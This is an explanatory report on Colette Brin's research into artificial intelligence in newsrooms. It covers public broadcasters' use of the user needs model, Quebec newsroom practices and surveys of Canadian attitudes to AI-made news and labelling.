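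Later research supports her concern about the consequences for newsrooms. Parker, Ross and colleagues (2024) found in *Vieilles nouvelles, nouvelle réalité* that after a year Canadian outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram and had not made up the loss on other platforms. For *Blocage des nouvelles sur Meta*, Thibault and Forest (2026) interviewed Quebec web journalists, including the editor of a digital outlet whose traffic had collapsed and a magazine journalist who went without pay for three months while looking for other revenue. But the immediate effect on Radio-Canada was much smaller.

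## What does she say about artificial intelligence in newsrooms?

Brin thinks newsrooms should use AI where it helps them serve their audiences, with people in control and without rushing. She makes this case mainly in two reports for Obvia, one on public service media (2025) and one on culture and news media in Quebec (2026).

### Public broadcasters and the needs of their audiences

Brin submitted *Médias publics, IA responsable et besoins des utilisateurs* (Brin, 2025) to the UK Foreign Office in June 2025. She drew on published research, a student's review of public broadcasters' AI charters and a workshop in London on February 26, 2025, where researchers met with staff from the BBC, Radio-Canada and French, Belgian and Swiss public broadcasters. The workshop's rules kept remarks anonymous, so readers can't tell which points came from people who run the tools she describes. Brin discloses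 in a footnote that she wrote the report in English and translated it into French with the free version of DeepL, an AI translator.

She argues that public broadcasters are well placed to deal with AI because they have a public mandate, fairly stable funding and relatively high trust. But they don't always start from what the public needs. She cites a study by Direito-Rebollal and Donders, who found that innovation projects at some public broadcasters focused more on technology than on users.

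The user needs model instead sorts stories by what they do for the audience. It grew out of a 2016 review at the BBC World Service. Most of the service's online articles gave updates on events, and these attracted very little engagement. Dmitry Shishkin then developed a machine-learning system to sort large numbers of articles by need. The current model has eight needs in four groups, which Brin illustrates with possible stories about volcanoes.

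| Focus | Need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Update me | A volcano erupts in Iceland |
| Facts | Keep me engaged | Politicians react to the eruption |
| Context | Educate me | Why people live near a volcano |
| Context | Give me perspective | Climate change is making volcanoes more dangerous |
| Emotion | Inspire me | A hero saves a whole family after the eruption |
| Emotion | Amuse me | Striking images of an erupting volcano |
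| Action | Help me | These volcanoes are dangerous to climb |
| Action | Connect me | Volunteers wanted after the eruption |

An editor who sees that almost every story about the eruption is an update can commission something else. AI can sort the stories and suggest new angles. Radio Télévision Suisse (RTS), Switzerland's French-language public broadcaster, has built a web application called BakerStreet for this and other tasks. Staff can use it to transcribe, translate or summarise text, audio and video. They choose from a shared library of instructions for the AI, including some for proposing angles. RTS also surveyed its public and found that people wanted to be comforted, a need missing from the list. They gave it as a major reason for using services such as Netflix and Spotify.

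A model based on what individuals want could crowd out important stories that few people ask for. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO has responded by adding the needs of society, which include hearing from people who are often left out and holding the powerful to account.

Brin calls the model promising for winning back trust and attention but presents no test of whether it does. Her account of BakerStreet comes largely from Jean-Paul Persiali, who is responsible for the tool at RTS. The table of needs comes from a publication co-produced by Smartocto, a company that sells audience analytics to newsrooms.

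### Her case for caution

Brin bases part of her case on reliability, which worries even journalists who use AI. In an Australian survey by Thomson and colleagues, 80% of journalists had used at least one generative AI tool, which produces text, images or sound on request. But 70% of them did not trust the results.

The savings are uncertain too. In a 2025 report for the European Broadcasting Union, Borchardt found that newsrooms were not weighing the costs of their AI tools against the benefits. She also noted that keeping a "human in the loop", the rule that a person checks what the system produces, takes time and limits how much more a newsroom can produce with AI. Brin supports this rule, even though the checks would use up some of the time that AI is meant to save.

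She borrowed the comparison to a gold rush, in which few of the earliest arrivals make money and equipment suppliers often do better. She also suggested that excitement about generative AI might have peaked. That suggestion is now dated because AI development has since sped up, but her concerns about cost and oversight don't depend on it.

Brin wants broadcasters to involve journalists from the start, study what audiences need, and share the results of their experiments. She cites Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish media group JP/Politiken, on how to launch a tool carefully. He recommends testing it with a small team, then holding workshops with a few journalists, and only then offering it to the whole newsroom with training and support.

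### How Quebec newsrooms use AI

Brin does her work on Quebec with Véronique Guèvremont, her co-lead at Obvia. They first edited *Intelligence artificielle, culture et médias* (Guèvremont and Brin, 2024), a collection on subjects ranging from artistic creation and copyright to the algorithms that recommend news. According to the summary on Obvia's *Intelligence artificielle, culture et médias* page, some contributors trusted AI to help creators, but most mainly raised concerns or questions, though the university's news site presented the book as covering both sides of the question (ULaval Nouvelles, *Quel avenir pour la culture et les médias*, 2024).

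Their next project was a study for the Quebec government, *Enjeux de l’intelligence artificielle pour les milieux de la culture* (Guèvremont and Brin, 2026), published in May 2026. Obvia, the province's culture ministry and its public research fund funded it. The team interviewed 57 people, 33 about culture and 24 about news media. The media group consisted of nine managers, four representatives of unions, associations and similar organisations, five practitioners with AI expertise, and six academics.

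Guèvremont and Brin give conflicting dates for their research. They place the first step, a review of documents, in the summer and autumn of 2025, but date the interviews that followed to the winter and spring of 2025. They also say the study had been running since 2024, so the review most likely took place that year, before the interviews. If so, most of what the interviewees said was about a year old when the report came out, though Guèvremont and Brin added some later events.

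Guèvremont and Brin divide newsroom uses of AI into three classes, based on how common they are and how risky people consider them.

Journalists use AI for internal, low-risk tasks such as transcribing interviews, translating text, suggesting headlines and searching large sets of documents. The Canadian Press, for example, uses a tool called Ultrad to translate its stories from English into French. Interviewees were keenest on transcription, which a former radio journalist called unbearable to do by hand, though others complained that the tools made errors with accents and slang.

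Newsrooms were much more reluctant to use AI in ways visible to the public. Radio-Canada publishes AI-written summaries and offers articles read by a synthetic voice, which helps people who are blind or have difficulty reading. For the 2025 federal election, it also built a tool for comparing party platforms. To reduce the risk of error, the tool drew on answers staff had written in advance. The radio group Arsenal Media met more resistance when it tested synthetic voices for its newscasts. Quebec's federation of professional journalists saw the test as a way to replace people.

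Interviewees regarded some uses of AI as dangerous or prohibited. They rejected AI-generated images and articles written entirely by AI, and said that Quebec newsrooms did not produce such articles. They also worried about giving confidential material to outside AI companies. *La Presse* banned sharing such material in October 2025, and one interviewee's newsroom blocks ChatGPT. In November 2025, journalists denounced *Le Journal de Sherbrooke*, a site whose text and images appeared to be AI-generated and whose design imitated that of a Quebec newspaper group.

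The classes are less distinct than they seem. Guèvremont and Brin discuss research with general chatbots under internal, low-risk uses, but warn that the answers can be false or biased. One interviewee called such research a big mistake. The public never sees this use, but it can still introduce an error into a story.

The authors also acknowledge that most of their interviewees were managers or practitioners who specialise in AI, so the view that journalists have little use for these tools may be more common in newsrooms than it was in the interviews. This mix of interviewees limits what the study can establish about everyday practice, because managers know the rules of their newsroom but may not know what each journalist does.

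Pasquier and colleagues surveyed 400 Canadian and international journalists in late 2024, and Obvia's *Journalisme et médias publics* (2025) summarises the results. About 64% had used generative AI at work, and 26% said they depended on it for some tasks. Where employers encouraged its use, 85% of journalists used it, and 51% still did under more restrictive policies. Many hesitated to tell others, so managers may underestimate how much their staff use it.

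### Human review and labels

Quebec's press council updated its ethics guide in 2024 to cover AI. Under the guide, a person must exercise editorial control over any AI-generated content before publication, and news outlets should label such content. CBC/Radio-Canada also requires human supervision. The media professionals whom Guèvremont and Brin interviewed strongly supported human review and agreed that outlets are responsible for everything they publish.

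The main reason to review AI output is that it can present false information as fact, an error known as a hallucination. All the media interviewees raised this problem. Guèvremont and Brin cite a 2025 test by Roy, in which nine AI models answered questions about Quebec news and only 47% of the answers were reliable. They include no newer test, and developers have since released much stronger models, so this figure can't be applied to the systems of late 2026. Outlets still need to review AI output because they have to answer for their mistakes, but poor quality is now a weaker reason to avoid AI.

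Labelling is harder to put into practice. Interviewees agreed with the principle and saw a clear need for a label when the audience hears a synthetic voice or reads an AI-written summary. They were less sure about work in which AI played a small part. Some feared that labels would make the public suspicious or divide journalists into those who use AI and supposedly more authentic ones who don't. Very strict rules could also lead journalists to hide what they do.

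### What Canadians think of AI-made news

The interviewees' fears have some basis in public opinion. *Digital News Report Canada 2025 Data* (Brin, Charlton and Marois, 2025) has the latest Canadian figures on comfort with AI-made news, from early 2025. The 2026 edition does not include the question. The table gives percentages of respondents, leaving out those who said they didn't know.

| How the news is produced | Comfortable | Neither | Uncomfortable |
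|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 17 | 24 | 52 |
| By a journalist, with some help from AI | 37 | 30 | 27 |

Canadians seem to care whether journalists or AI do most of the work. Francophones were less comfortable than Anglophones with journalists using AI (29% compared with 40%).

Respondents expected news made mostly by AI to be cheaper and more up to date than news from journalists, but less accurate and less trustworthy. Among adults under 35, 28% thought such news would be more trustworthy and 34% thought it would be less so, compared with 11% and 40% of older adults.

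Few Canadians get news directly from AI. Brin and colleagues report that in 2026, 8% had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 6% a year earlier. 13% trusted most news from chatbots, compared with 15% for social media and 27% for search engines. Of the 166 respondents who used chatbots for news, 41% had asked for a summary of a story, and three-quarters said they clicked through to the original source at least sometimes.

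Canadians also want to know when newsrooms use AI. In a survey described in the Local News Research Project's *Transparency and trust*, more than 85% of respondents wanted newsrooms to be open about it, and three-quarters wanted labels on AI-created content. But the survey also suggests that labels would reduce trust. More than half of respondents had high trust in news produced only by people, but the share fell as AI did more of the work, to just over 10% for news produced by AI alone, as Toronto Metropolitan University (2024) also reports. Experiments by Toff and Simon, which Guèvremont and Brin cite, also found that people judged news less reliable when they believed AI had contributed to it.

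Outlets may therefore lose some trust by labelling AI content, but they risk losing more if they hide it and people find out. Brin recognised this dilemma in her 2025 report but did not resolve it. If the public objects mainly to AI doing most of the work, labels that explain what the journalist did may damage trust less than a simple "AI" tag.

A Canadian Journalism Foundation (2025) survey found that 88% of Canadians were concerned about AI-generated deception in the news. That concern also covers fakes made by people outside journalism.

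### Are Quebec newsrooms behind or just careful?

Olivier Blais, co-founder of the Montreal company Moov AI, has said that Quebec is behind in using AI, including in the media. His company develops AI tools and has worked with Radio-Canada, so it would benefit from faster adoption. But others have made similar comments. One interviewee recalled a colleague at the Belgian broadcaster RTBF who found it funny that Canada had the AI experts but did not use them.

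Guèvremont and Brin ask whether this is really a delay or a sensible distance from the hype. They cite research showing that competitive pressure led some media organisations elsewhere to adopt tools without considering the ethics or checking whether the tools were useful. They also cite Felix Simon, who found in 2024 that news organisations had turned to AI partly hoping to ease their financial crisis. Guèvremont and Brin conclude that AI does not seem to have eased it.

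Brin subtitled her Oxford talk *Prudence Over Hype*. In its abstract, she described Quebec's news media as "generally cautious and discreet" about AI and said that executives wanted to avoid feeding public mistrust. Such discretion is hard to reconcile with the openness that the public and the press council want.

Caution also explains only part of the slow adoption. Guèvremont and Brin's interviewees described several other obstacles:

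- Some journalists see little use for AI in their work.
- Many lack the technical knowledge to use it well.
- Large organisations are slow to change their routines.
- Small and community outlets lack the money, staff and time to experiment.

A community outlet that can't afford to test an AI tool is held back by money rather than prudence. One interviewee's organisation, by contrast, had a large AI team working on about 20 projects at once. Quebec's newsrooms vary too much to be described collectively as either prudent or behind. The study also has no figures comparing adoption in Quebec with adoption elsewhere, so it can't show whether the province is behind.

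### The recommendations for news media

The report ends with 22 recommendations, the last seven of which concern the media:

16. Bring together the press council, journalists' federation, media associations and unions to consider how AI is changing journalism.
17. Support training for journalists and managers on confidential data, false content, bias and the hidden use of AI.
18. Encourage experimentation and the sharing of expertise, especially with freelancers and community media.
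19. Encourage developers and media organisations to create AI tools for journalism together.
20. Give more support to joint research by universities and the media.
21. Regulate the development of AI systems to promote information that is reliable, transparent and traceable.
22. Make sure that the ethical rules on AI in journalism can be applied, and publicise them widely.

Most of these recommendations directly address obstacles that interviewees described. Several would need public money, but the authors give no costs or order of priority. Researchers like them would also benefit from recommendation 20. The authors acknowledge that regulating AI development is beyond their mandate, and they don't explain what form the rules should take.

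Recommendation 22 may be the hardest to carry out. AI-generated text is difficult to detect, so the press council depends largely on newsrooms to be honest about what they use. Its rules also don't cover everyone who publishes what looks like news. The council declined to consider a complaint about *Le Journal de Sherbrooke* because, in its view, the site was not a news outlet.
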